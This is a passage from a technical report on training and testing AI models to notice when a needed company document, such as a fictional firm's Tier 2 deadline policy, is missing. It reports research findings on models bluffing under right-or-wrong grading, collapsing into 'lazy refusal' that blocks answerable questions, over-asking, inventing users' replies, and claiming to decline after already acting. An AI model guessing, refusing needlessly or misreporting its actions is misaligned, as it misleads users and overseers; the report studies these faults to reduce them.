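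The second row shows that planning alone didn't solve this. The agent planned an average of 4.1 questions but asked only 3.3, because it often became confident after a few answers and skipped the rest. In the third row, software kept the list of questions outside the model's text, and the agent couldn't submit an answer until it had asked each question or deliberately dropped it. This reduced silent assumptions on all three sets of requests, but it didn't always improve accuracy. On a harder set of 225 requests, accuracy was 67.1% with or without the list.

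Halden could use a short version of such a list. If the assistant notes that it needs the definition of "Tier 2", the deadline and the rule for counting days, software could stop it from giving a final date until the assistant has found each item, asked for it or told the employee it's missing.

The studies' results probably differ because of what the simulated users knew. In the database study, the users had reference answers to the marked details and could tell the agent when a question had no answer. The researchers also kept only requests that the agent could solve once it had those details, so conditions were nearly ideal for asking. In the browser study, the users often made up answers, and most failures had other causes. The decision rule's *s* was therefore high in the database study and much lower in the browser study. An assistant at Halden will meet both kinds of user, and it can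 raise *s* by asking for something the employee can look up.

### Whether to ask first or proceed on an assumption

Developers disagree about what an assistant should do by default. Some want it to ask before it answers, while others want it to give its best answer, state the assumption and let the user correct it.

The argument for asking first is that people drop the caveats when they reuse an answer. The employee may write "thirty days" in her calendar or forward it to a colleague, probably without the words "assuming Halden follows common practice". Even with the caveat, she has to judge the risk herself, and she may have asked precisely because she doesn't know how much these rules vary. If she has the policy, asking for it lets the model use the actual rule instead of guessing. The database results support this case by showing how many apparently good answers can depend on unchecked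 assumptions.

On the other side, an answer with a stated assumption always gives the user something, while a question may get no reply. People also find it easier to correct a draft than to list everything they want. Many questions are poor, as the 609 in the browser study show, and an assistant that keeps asking them will teach people to ignore it. If the assumption is usually right and mistakes have minor consequences, a question wastes most users' time.

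OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. According to the list in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the February 2025 edition included the guideline "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate". In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) applied the idea to agents that take actions, using the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". This edition says the assistant should consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals and ask "as appropriate", which leaves the model to judge when to ask.

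OpenAI has revised the Spec since then, so the 2025 wording may be out of date. In August 2026, OpenAI clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). Both changes are relevant to questions about private documents. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized the Spec around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and honesty, and adjusted some default behaviours, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

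In its June system card, Anthropic says a model should ask for a missing attachment. This doesn't directly cover the Tier 2 question, which mentions no document.

Much of the disagreement disappears once developers consider how much of the answer is missing. When the employee asks for her deadline, the whole answer is missing and a reply that assumes thirty days is only a guess, so the assistant should normally ask or decline. If she asks for help writing the exception request, the policy might affect only a few lines. The assistant can write the rest, leave a visible blank for the deadline and ask for the policy in the same message.

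Drafting also works well when the next step is hard to undo. In the browser study, some users asked for a draft or a chance to review before the agent submitted anything. When the agent stopped there, the automatic checker counted this as a failure because the agent hadn't completed the original task, but 62% of those users considered the job done when they received the draft. An assistant that can file forms at Halden could prepare the exception, show the employee which details it assumed, and wait for her approval before sending it.

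## Training a model to notice the gap and respond to it

An assistant that tells the Halden employee "thirty days" may be doing what its training rewarded, because many tests and training procedures score a guess at least as highly as a request for the policy. A developer can change the scoring, but the grader also needs access to the policy, and the training data must include questions whose document is missing.

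### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student with a 10% chance of being right gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing and nothing by leaving the question blank, so she should guess however unsure she is.

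Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed score models this way. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer containing made-up facts. Developers choose models and training methods partly by such scores, so they can end up favouring models that guess.

Kalai and colleagues also argue that models start making up some facts before any grading. A model first learns to imitate text, which can teach it patterns such as spelling but not arbitrary facts it has rarely or never seen. If a fifth of the birthdays in its training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to make up at least a fifth of birthdays. Halden's ten-day deadline is just as arbitrary. Later training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know, but right-or-wrong grading discourages this.

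Their remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *k*. If the model has a chance *p* of being right, answering earns on average

*p* − *k*(1 − *p*)

This is positive only when *p* is above *k*/(1 + *k*). That threshold is 0.5 for a penalty of 1, 0.75 for a penalty of 3 and 0.9 for a penalty of 9. (The 2025 paper pairs 0.75 with a penalty of 2, but its own formula gives 3.) A developer can set *k* according to how much harm a mistake would do. When missing the deadline was ten times as bad for the employee as having to find the page, answering was the better choice only above 0.9, which corresponds to a penalty of 9.

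A model can adjust to the penalty for wrong answers only if it is told what the penalty is. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) therefore put the scoring rule in the prompt. They gave 4,326 short factual questions to four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, with and without a simple safeguard, in which the model answered each question twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved the score at every penalty.

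Even with the rule, the models answered too often. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering.

### When the grader can't see the handbook

A penalty works only if the grader recognizes a wrong answer. Suppose six companies in ten allow thirty days and the model tells every employee "thirty days". A grader with each company's handbook marks 60% of these answers right. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, the average score is 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6, so the model would do better to ask.

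A grader without the handbooks, perhaps another language model that has also learned that thirty days is common, may mark every answer right, giving an average score of 1. Raising the penalty then has no effect because the grader never applies it. Asking for the policy scores 0, so training would discourage the right behaviour.

Kalai and colleagues leave this problem open. Their definition of an error covers only what someone can judge from the prompt and the response, so it misses cases such as a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about cellphones. They also warn that language models used as graders may sometimes mark a bluff as correct.

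Hedging can make the problem even harder to see. In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, and all three gave made-up answers. ChatGPT's reply began with a caveat that the meaning depends on context, then gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Inside a company, PGGB could be a project or a committee, and a grader without the company's glossary might give that reply credit for its caution.

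The grader needs the document even when the model doesn't have it. A developer can arrange this by writing questions from a document, then removing the part that contains the answers from the model's copy.

### Training data with the document removed

One policy can supply several kinds of training example.

| What the model sees | Question | Reply to reward |
|---|---|---|
| Halden's exceptions policy, which allows ten working days | "How many days do I have to file a Tier 2 exception?" | "Ten working days." |
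| The same policy without its Tier 2 section | The same | "I can't see the section on Tier 2. Could you paste it?" |
| The policy, edited to allow ninety days | The same | "Ninety days." |
| No company document | "How many hours does Article 33 of the GDPR allow for notifying the authority of a breach?" | "72 hours." |

The first two rows are a matched pair, two versions of one item that differ only in whether the needed document is present. The question is the same in both, so the model has to check the visible context to decide whether to ask. The developer should replace the missing document with an unrelated section of similar length, or the model may learn to ask whenever a document is short. No other page should reveal the deadline, a precaution Foo and colleagues also took.

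Editing the policy to say ninety days helps detect a model that ignores the page, because a model can give the usual answer of thirty without reading anything. The developer should use many different numbers, so that the model doesn't just learn to say "ninety", and should also make a version with the section removed. The right reply to that version is to ask what the section says, because the visible context doesn't show it.

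Including general questions in the training data keeps the model from asking for clarification every time. Some of these questions should look local, such as one about Tier 1 capital in banking, so that the model doesn't learn to ask whenever it sees the word "Tier".

In *Boundary-Aware NL2SQL*, Tian, Shen and colleagues (2026) built this kind of data at Li Auto, a Chinese carmaker. They started with business questions and correct database queries, then created cases where the model shouldn't write a query. For some, they deleted a column, such as the car series name, from the database description. For others, they asked about metrics with no definition, such as "High-Intent Leads", or left out a detail that a metric's definition requires. "Net New Leads", for example, requires a car series, so the model should ask which one if the question doesn't specify it.

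They also rearranged some of the tables and changed the correct queries to match. This serves much the same purpose as the edited policy, because a model that reproduces a familiar query instead of reading the current description gets the wrong result.

### From "I don't know" to a useful question

An early approach, R-Tuning (2024), taught abstention by example. It finds the training questions that a model gets wrong, changes their answers to "I don't know", and trains the model on the new answers. This makes sense for public facts, where a wrong answer usually means that the model lacks the fact. For local rules, the label would depend on whether the model happened to guess correctly. If a company allows thirty days and the model answers "thirty days" without seeing the policy, R-Tuning would train it to keep giving that answer.

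In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 2 billion parameters using a variant of R-Tuning, followed by a second stage that rewarded abstention. They compared this with a cruder version that changed a random 30% of the answers to "I don't know". On maths problems, the crude version did better, with 35% right and 26% wrong, against 21% right and 34% wrong for R-Tuning. They attribute this to the R-Tuned model already replying "I don't know" about 60% of the time before the second stage began. On medical questions, R-Tuning did better, with 47% right against 39%, but the test had only around 100 questions, so neither method is a clear winner.

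Even a well-timed "I don't know" leaves the Halden employee with nothing to do next. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2025), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, offered a way to reward questions. Developers often train models on pairs of replies, with a label showing which is better. A rater who sees only the two replies can easily prefer a direct answer to a question. Their method simulates the turns that would follow each reply and bases the label on those turns. The request for Halden's policy would then be labeled better, because it leads to "ten working days" while the generic answer leads to a missed deadline.

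*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to reward a model for naming what is missing. The model writes several replies to each question, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

| Question | Reply | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable | Right answer | 1 |
| Answerable | Wrong answer | 0 |
| Answerable | "I don't know" | −1 |
| Unanswerable | Any answer | 0 |
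| Unanswerable | "I don't know", without correctly naming what is missing | 0.3 |
| Unanswerable | "I don't know", with the missing item correctly named | 1 |

These numbers affect how sure the model must be before it abstains. Suppose it would have an even chance of answering correctly if the question were answerable. If it can name the missing item, abstaining is the better choice once it thinks the question is at least 60% likely to be unanswerable. If it can't, that threshold rises to about 83%. The scheme therefore favours a model that can work out what it lacks. For the Tier 2 question, "I don't know" would score 0.3 and a request for the exceptions policy would score 1.

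Abstain-R1 has 3 billion parameters. It was first trained to imitate about 4,600 examples written by a larger model, then trained with reinforcement learning on questions, roughly 30% of which were unanswerable. The table shows results on the researchers' own test of about 2,900 questions.

| Model | Unanswerable: abstained | Unanswerable: abstained and named the gap | Answerable: right | Answerable: abstained |
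|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, the starting model | 9.4% | 0.6% | 48.8% | 18.8% |
| Abstain-R1 | 68.1% | 55.1% | 57.2% | 20.4% |
| The same training without unanswerable questions | 4.4% | 3.1% | 67.5% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52.2% | 46.5% | 78.6% | 8.5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B with five examples in its prompt | 66.2% | 60.1% | 70.8% | 15.0% |

Liang and colleagues conclude that the model learned to abstain without losing its ability to answer, which is true compared with the starting model. But the same training without unanswerable questions produced a model that answered correctly about ten points more often and almost never abstained needlessly, so learning to abstain did leave the model worse at answering than it could have been.

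Only one of the five examples in the last row's prompt was unanswerable, yet the 32-billion-parameter model identified what was missing more often than Abstain-R1 and answered more questions correctly. For a developer with a larger model, examples in the prompt are worth trying before any training.

### Scoring a question by what the reply reveals

Abstain-R1 needs a reference description of what is missing. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, reward a clarifying question by how much the user's reply helps. Their method, CIGAsk, uses a frozen copy of the model, one that training doesn't change, to estimate the probability of the right answer with and without the reply. The information gain is

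ln P(right answer | conversation with the reply) − ln P(right answer | conversation without it)

Suppose the frozen copy gives "ten working days" a probability of 0.05 before the employee replies. If the assistant asks for the Tier 2 section and she pastes it, the probability might rise to 0.90, a gain of 2.89. CIGAsk caps the gain at 2 and multiplies it by 0.3, so the question earns 0.6. If the assistant asks "Calendar days or working days?" and she knows, the probability might rise to 0.10, and the question earns about 0.2. If the assistant asks "Could you give me more context?" and she repeats that she means Tier 2 exceptions, the probability stays at 0.05 and the question earns nothing.

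The information gain reward trains the model in how to ask, but a reply without a question earns none of it, even when a question was needed. Li and colleagues therefore add a bonus or penalty for when to ask. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous question, and loses 0.3 for failing to do so or for asking about a clear one. Answering a clear question directly earns only the ordinary reward for a good answer.

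They trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, using GPT-4o to play a user who knew what the question meant. The main test, PACIFIC, has 1,952 questions about financial tables and text. One question, for example, asks for a figure without saying which year. The answer score, from 0 to 1, measures word overlap with the reference answer.

| 7B model | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions | Answer score |
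|---|---|---|---|
| Full CIGAsk | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |
| Without the signed bonus | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 |
| Without the information gain | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 |
| Without either | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.683 |

The bonus has the larger effect on how often the model asks. On questions where it did ask, removing the information gain lowered the answer score from 0.768 to 0.700, which suggests the gain makes its questions more useful.

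Using a frozen copy of the model to score the questions also matters. When the model in training scored its own questions instead, the answer score fell to 0.607 and the model asked about only 23.3% of ambiguous questions.

CIGAsk would fit matched pairs well. It needs a right answer and a label showing whether the model should ask, and the developer has both after deleting a section from a known document. But the simulated user would have to change, because in PACIFIC the user knows which year she meant. A simulated Halden employee should sometimes paste the policy, sometimes fail to find it and sometimes half remember the deadline, as real employees would.

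### How much abstaining should pay

An abstention reward that is slightly too high can stop a model from answering at all. Jha and colleagues tested this on medical multiple-choice questions, giving 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and a varying reward, *r*, for "I don't know". By the same arithmetic as before, answering has the higher expected reward when the chance of being right is above (1 + *r*)/2. The last two columns show the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and "I don't know".

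| Reward for "I don't know" | Break-even chance | Granite 3.3, 2B | Qwen 3, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

With a reward of −0.5, the break-even chance equals that of a blind guess among four options, and neither model ever abstained. Granite, which got about half the questions right, changed abruptly as the break-even point reached 50%, while the more accurate Qwen changed gradually. A developer who moves to a new model should therefore set the reward again. With around 100 test questions, these percentages can be off by up to ten points, but Granite's shift was far larger.

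On maths problems, a reward of −0.25 had no such effect. Granite almost never wrote "I don't know", and reinforcement learning can only strengthen replies that a model sometimes produces. After Granite had imitated examples of abstention, a reward of −0.5 led it to abstain on 39% of the problems in the version with random labels. Halden's developers should also show a model examples of replies that ask for a missing policy before they start rewarding such replies.

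*To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports an even sharper collapse in agents that search before answering. The 7-billion-parameter model received a reward of 0 for a wrong answer. It learned to answer 49% of questions correctly when there was no reward for abstaining, but it abstained on 99.9% when abstaining earned a fixed reward of 0.05. In theory, answering had the higher expected reward whenever the chance of being right was above 5%. The researchers think models tend toward "lazy refusal" because refusing is much easier than a search with several steps. The agent may have learned to take the small, certain reward before it could search well enough to earn the larger one.

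Their method, AWA-RL, sets the reward separately for each question. A version of the agent that has not learned to abstain first attempts the question several times, which gives an estimated success rate *p*. The basic reward for abstaining is then

1 − *p*^γ

where γ is a setting the researchers call "courage". With γ at 0.2, abstaining earns 0.13 on a question the agent gets right half the time and 0.45 on one it gets right 5% of the time. If the agent abstains more than expected during training, the reward falls, and if it abstains less, the reward rises.

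This reduced wrong answers from about 44% to 28% in an agent that had first imitated 5,000 searches, while right answers fell only from 55.2% to 52.9%. A fixed reward of 0.2 reduced wrong answers by about as much but lowered right answers to 48.8%.

For local rules, *p* has the same flaw as R-Tuning's labels. If a company's rule matches common practice, the agent will often be right without seeing the policy, so AWA-RL would give it little reward for abstaining. A developer could use the method for questions whose document is available but hard to find. When the document is missing, the reward for asking should depend only on its absence.

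### Refusals and follow-up questions about company metrics

Li Auto's training comes closest to the Halden case, because the right reply depends on one company's definitions. Li Auto trained BAR-SQL, a model with only 1.7 billion parameters, to imitate about 20,000 examples and then trained it further with reinforcement learning.

For each question, the model had to write a database query, ask for a detail, or explain why it couldn't answer. A program scored queries mainly by running them and scored written replies by their similarity to a reference. Under the published formula, a good refusal earns about 3.4 points. An invented query that runs scores lower but still earns 1.9 points for its format and valid syntax.

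| Model | Vague wording | Deleted column | Undefined metric | Missing required detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.1% | 18.6% | 87.5% | 17.8% |
| GPT-5 | 5.6% | 13.8% | 70.5% | 48.2% |
| BAR-SQL after imitation only | 68.8% | 42.4% | 86.1% | 55.8% |
| BAR-SQL after both stages | 94.5% | 93.3% | 92.3% | 92.4% |

The second stage also raised accuracy on standard queries from 62.3% to 90.8%, so the model wasn't just refusing more.

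The general models did best on questions about undefined metrics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 handled those nearly as well as BAR-SQL but failed on most questions about a deleted column. A strange metric name may be enough to alert a model that a definition is missing, while a familiar column such as the car series is easy to invent.

The comparison exaggerates BAR-SQL's lead. The 1,262 test questions were not in its training data but came from the same synthetic collection, so it had been trained on Li Auto's rules and the expected style of reply. The two general models had not, and both have stronger successors. Still, the results suggest that a company could train a small model to recognize gaps in its own metrics.

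### How training goes wrong

Several studies measured over-asking. In *Abstain-R1*, removing the penalty for needless abstention raised the share of answerable questions on which the model abstained from 20.4% to 36.2%, and its correct answers fell from 57.2% to 46.1%. Abstention on unanswerable questions rose to 82.4%, so a developer who looked only at those questions would have thought the change helped.

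CIGAsk asked for clarification on 26% of clear questions. Because only about 16% of PACIFIC's questions are ambiguous, roughly six in ten of the model's clarifying questions would have been unnecessary. A version trained from Google's Gemma 2 9B asked for clarification on 81.3% of ambiguous questions and 3.1% of clear ones, so only about one in six of its clarifying questions would have been unnecessary. Tian and colleagues noticed that BAR-SQL asked about irrelevant slang early in training and later stopped, but they didn't report how often it did this.

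CIGAsk's answer scores indirectly measure vague questions. In one example, a model guided only by a prompt asked for "more context" about an operating loss, got no useful information from the reply and gave the wrong figure. CIGAsk asked which period the user meant and gave the right figure. Li and colleagues also found that removing the signed bonus roughly doubled the share of questions that failed. The model often wrote a question and then a plausible reply to it, without waiting for the user. At Halden, such a model might ask for the policy and then invent its text instead of waiting for the employee to paste it.

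A poor simulated user can spoil this kind of training, because asking rarely helps a model if the replies are usually wrong. When a 3-billion-parameter model played the user, CIGAsk asked about only 46.2% of ambiguous questions. In a check of eight cases, that simulated user's reply matched the intended meaning only once, while a 7-billion-parameter model's reply matched it every time.

Stock refusals are easy to miss in a simple count of abstentions. When trained without the initial imitation stage, Abstain-R1 still abstained on 65.1% of unanswerable questions but correctly named the gap on only 8.5%. In BAR-SQL's training, the similarity measure might score two refusals that name different metrics as so alike that both earn full credit. Tian and colleagues didn't test for this separately.

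The studies give only partial evidence on whether the skill transfers to new settings. On SelfAware, which Abstain-R1 had not trained on, abstention on unanswerable questions rose from 82.3% to 91.4%. CIGAsk asked for clarification on only 5.6% and 9.4% of the questions in two sets of public trivia and search questions, which suggests it won't ask every time. But its results on other clarification benchmarks came from training it again on each one.

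The effect of adding unanswerable questions to training can depend heavily on what the model has already learned. Zhang and colleagues trained an agent on a set of questions of which 30% were unanswerable. The agent abstained 52.2% of the time when it had skipped the imitation stage, but only 1.8% of the time when it had completed that stage first.

Abstention can also depend heavily on the prompt. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a 14-billion-parameter model on AbstentionBench, which includes many questions a model should decline. Before they trained it, the model abstained on 59.5% of those questions when the prompt told it to consider abstaining, but on only 38.7% without that instruction. They argue that models trained to refuse may learn to do so only in familiar settings, and their alternative is to train a model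 to judge which of two chains of reasoning is more trustworthy. This improved abstention compared with a standard training pipeline, but they didn't test it on private documents.

None of these studies tested its model on questions from employees whose documents were actually missing. The gaps were also simpler than most real ones. One example in *Abstain-R1* asks for *x*² + *y* without defining *y*, so the text itself shows that something is missing, whereas the Tier 2 question reads as complete. A company's files may also contain an old edition, a draft or a subsidiary's rule in place of the missing section, and a model trained only on examples where the section was deleted could mistake any of these for the right one. The training set should therefore include pairs in which an outdated or inapplicable page replaces the right one, with a reward for saying why that page doesn't settle the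 question.

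## Testing whether an assistant notices the gap

No public benchmark contains Halden's rules, so the company's IT department has to build its own test to find out whether its assistant makes up deadlines. Marking the replies takes more care than writing the questions, because an automatic grader can easily mistake a cautious guess for an admission that the policy is missing.

### Building a test for one organization

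Two or three people who know the company's documents could build a first version in six steps.

1. Collect real questions from chat logs and help-desk tickets, and keep the wording. An employee types "how long for a tier 2?" A tidier version that names Halden and its policy would give the assistant a hint that it won't get in practice.
2. Mark the passage that settles each question. Two people should do this separately. If they pick different passages, the company may have conflicting rules, and the question belongs in a group of its own.
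3. Turn each question into a matched pair, built like the ones for training. Some pairs should replace the right passage with last year's edition or a subsidiary's rule.
4. Choose rules that differ from common practice, so that a guess can't pass for a reading of the policy. The team can ask the assistant each question without any document and keep the ones it gets wrong.
5. Add general questions, including some that look local. Without them, an assistant that always asked for a document would do well, as it would on Anthropic's missing-reference test.
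6. Score what the assistant asks for as well as whether it asks, because a vague question won't get the employee her deadline.

Testing only on unusual rules makes the assistant look worse than it is in daily use, because the team has excluded every question that a guess would answer correctly. The team should also keep a random sample of real questions to measure how often employees get wrong answers. The selected questions are better for comparing two assistants or two system prompts.

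With 100 pairs, a score near 50% is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. A model's answers also vary from run to run. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) uses 128 test pairs for each kind of abstention, generates three responses to every query, and reports the average and the spread. The spread covers only the model's randomness, so running 20 questions many times does not replace writing more questions.

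### Why invented documents help

A real handbook may be in the model's training data, so a right answer doesn't prove that the model read the page. The team can avoid this problem by inventing some of the documents.

*RepLiQA* (Monteiro, Noël and colleagues, 2024) contains 17,954 invented documents of about 1,000 words each, including 688 company policies. A contractor's writers made up the documents, which describe imaginary people, places and events, and other workers wrote five questions about each one. The researchers then gave several models questions from RepLiQA and from TriviaQA, whose answers are public, with and without the documents. Removing the documents barely lowered the scores on TriviaQA, but the models did badly on RepLiQA without them, so a right answer on RepLiQA is good evidence that the model read the document.

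About a fifth of the questions have no answer in their document. The question writers saw only an automatic summary, so they sometimes asked about things that aren't in the full text. Halden could do the same by showing a colleague only the headings of a policy and asking what she would want to know. Some of her questions will be about things the policy unintentionally leaves out, and these gaps are harder to spot than a deleted section.

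The models Monteiro and colleagues tested more often responded that they couldn't answer these questions when given the unhelpful document than when given no document. The models date from 2024, but a Halden test should include both conditions, since an employee may ask a question without attaching a document.

RepLiQA is a poor test for Halden. Its last part was due for release in June 2025, so current models may have trained on it. Its question writers were also told to name the person or place they meant, but real employees leave such details out. A made-up company name could even help the assistant, which might decline just because the name is unfamiliar. Halden's team should keep ordinary terms such as "exception" and "active customer" and change only the rules behind them.

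### Pairs of tasks that an agent should and shouldn't carry out

Matched pairs also work for agents that take actions. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks in simulated systems such as email, files and travel. The agent should carry out one task in each pair. The other task differs in a single respect that makes going ahead wrong, so the agent should refuse or ask. In one pair, the user asks for the ticket from the boarding-pass email for booking STN-48291. The altered request leaves out the booking number, and the inbox contains several boarding passes.

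The main score, paired accuracy, is the share of pairs in which the agent handles both versions correctly. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores 0%, and one that decides at random whether to act scores at most 25% on average.

| Model | Acted when it should | Abstained when it should | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
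| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of 17 models | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.7 tie on paired accuracy but make different mistakes. A company where a wrong action does lasting damage would probably prefer Opus 4.7, and one where people can easily undo mistakes might prefer Gemini. A developer should therefore report all three columns.

A model's skill at a task barely predicted whether it would notice that it shouldn't do that task. Within each model, the correlation between passing the two halves of a pair averaged −0.10. Newer models weren't consistently better at abstaining. Successive Claude and Gemini models abstained more accurately, while the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families got better at acting and worse at abstaining. A company should therefore rerun its test when it upgrades its model.

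Agents' success depended heavily on the kind of problem. They got both halves right in 67% of pairs when the altered version lacked a tool they needed, in about 51% when the request lacked a necessary detail, and in only 28% when records contradicted each other or the user. Two editions of a handbook with different deadlines would be a conflict of this last kind, so Halden's test should include several such conflicts.

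Agents also failed in different ways. On the tasks they should have declined, they abstained properly in 59.9% of runs and went ahead without objection in 19.7%. In another 17.8%, they did not act but never told the user that anything was wrong. In the remaining 2.6%, they appeared to decline when they had already acted or, in a few cases, delivered the report they should have withheld.

When evidence of the problem emerged only partway through a task, the agent had already seen that evidence in a tool's output in 74% of the failures, so better search wouldn't have helped in those cases.

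Each model did each task once, so its paired accuracy is uncertain by about 5.5 points either way. Newer models have also appeared since. A language model wrote the tasks, but the human checkers rated at least 92% of their samples as well designed, so Halden could generate pairs automatically and check a sample by hand. None of the pairs comes from an organization's own rules, and Liu and colleagues list tests based on such rules as future work.

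*COMPASS* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests whether chatbots obey policies in their system prompts, using policies written for eight imaginary organizations. One policy, for example, forbids a carmaker's chatbot to mention competitors. Seven models correctly answered at least 97% of plainly permitted questions but correctly refused only 13% to 40% of plainly forbidden ones. That is a serious weakness in following a policy the model can see. But an assistant with a perfect score could still make up Halden's deadline, because COMPASS doesn't test whether it notices that a policy is missing.

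### How many flags are warranted

A test with equal numbers of local and general questions can give a misleading picture of how an assistant would perform in an office where most questions are general. Suppose an assistant that can't see any company documents flags 80% of local questions, by asking for information or declining to answer, and needlessly flags 12% of general ones. These numbers are invented, as are the two workplaces in the table, each with 1,000 questions.

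| | General office: one question in ten is local | Help desk: half the questions are local |
|---|---|---|
| Local questions flagged | 80 | 400 |
| Local questions missed | 20 | 100 |
| Other questions flagged needlessly | 108 | 60 |
| Share of flags that are warranted | 43% | 87% |

The assistant is the same in both places, but in the general office more than half of its flags are pointless. Tests of false presuppositions can mislead in the same way when false premises are far more common in the test than in real questions.

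The share of local questions also affects where to set the threshold for flagging. In the earlier example, asking cost 1 unit, while answering without the policy cost 4 on average. Flagging a local question therefore saves 3 units, and flagging any other question wastes 1. If *x* is the chance that a question is local, the assistant should flag it when

3*x* > 1 − *x*

which means whenever *x* is above 0.25.

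This threshold applies in both workplaces, but only if *x* reflects the mix of questions there. Suppose the developer calibrated the assistant's score on a test in which half the questions were local. The score is then right for the help desk, where half the questions are also local. In the general office, the odds that a question is local are 1 to 9 instead of 1 to 1, so the developer has to convert each score to odds and divide by nine. A score of 0.75 means odds of 3 to 1, which become 1 to 3, or a chance of 0.25. The same assistant should therefore flag questions that score above 0.25 at the help desk and above 0.75 in the general office.

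The correction assumes that local questions are similar in both places. To use it, Halden needs to know what share of its own questions are local, which it can estimate from the random sample of its logs.

### When one kind of error costs more

Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tested models on a similar choice in law. Each of 5,314 items contains a passage from a US court opinion that cites another case, and the model has to pick that case's holding (what the court decided) from five candidates. Every item offers "none of these" as an option, and in 1,670 items Demir made it the correct answer by replacing the right holding with a similar one from a different case.

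The test included ordinary language models and "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. In the table, Jev, d1-ultra and pplx-decider are decision models.

| Model | Picked a holding when the right one was missing | Chose "none" when the right one was there | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 30.1% | 26.2% | 63.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.8% | 4.2% | 78.4% |
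| d1-ultra | 41.0% | 9.5% | 73.6% |
| pplx-decider | 56.5% | 1.8% | 73.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.6% | 2.1% | 50.1% |

Accuracy ranks pplx-decider well above Jev, although pplx-decider picked a wrong holding nearly twice as often when the right one was missing. Accuracy treats the two errors as equal, but a wrong citation can end up in a court filing, while a needless "none" costs a lawyer the time to look something up. Demir therefore scores each system by

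*k* × wrong citations + needless reviews

where *k* is how many times worse a wrong citation is than a needless review.

Gemini 3.8 Flash alone produced 18.4 wrong citations and 3.0 needless reviews per 100 items. When the system accepted Gemini's answer only if pplx-decider agreed, wrong citations fell to 9.4 and needless reviews rose to 12.7. If a wrong citation counts the same as a needless review (*k* = 1), Gemini alone has a slightly lower penalty than the pair, 21.4 against 22.1. If a wrong citation counts five times as much (*k* = 5), the pair has a much lower penalty, 59.7 against 95.0.

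Demir knows of no measured value for *k* in legal research and offers these values only as illustrations. Halden can estimate its own *k* by asking what happens to an employee who misses a deadline, and should probably use a different value for each kind of question.

The legal test was easier than Halden's in one respect, because every question included "none of these" as an option. An employee's question contains no such reminder. The legal test also used inexpensive models at low reasoning settings, so stronger models may abstain more reliably.

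### Judges that mistake a hedge for an abstention

Most developers have a language model grade the replies, because reading thousands by hand takes too long. The grading model has to distinguish an abstention from a generic answer with a caveat, even though both may contain the words "it depends on your company".

In their study of pairwise training, Li and colleagues compared an automatic detector of abstention with human annotators on 100 replies. The detector agreed with the majority of annotators on 84. It counted 43 replies as abstentions, while the annotators counted 33, and 13 of its 16 errors were answers it had mistaken for abstentions. Hedging caused most of these errors. Some replies discussed at length how little information there was before giving a definite answer.

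Such errors help bad assistants most. If Halden's judge had the same error rates, an assistant that abstained on 30% of the missing-document questions would appear to abstain on 41%, while one that abstained on 80% would appear to abstain on 77%. *AbstentionBench* (2025) compared three judge models of similar accuracy and chose the one that missed the fewest abstentions, but for Halden the more worrying mistake is counting an answer as an abstention.

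Clear instructions help a judge a great deal. Liu and colleagues revised their judge's instructions over several rounds, describing what does and doesn't count as abstention in each kind of task. The final judge's labels differed from the annotators' majority on only 4 of 200 replies, though in all four it marked an abstention where the majority didn't.

The judge read only the agent's final reply, so Liu and colleagues also checked the record of what the agent had done. This caught 98 of the 115 runs in which the judge had wrongly credited the agent with declining. Halden can do something similar with ordinary code. When the policy is missing, the reply shouldn't state a deadline as fact, so a program can send every reply that contains a number of days to a person for review.

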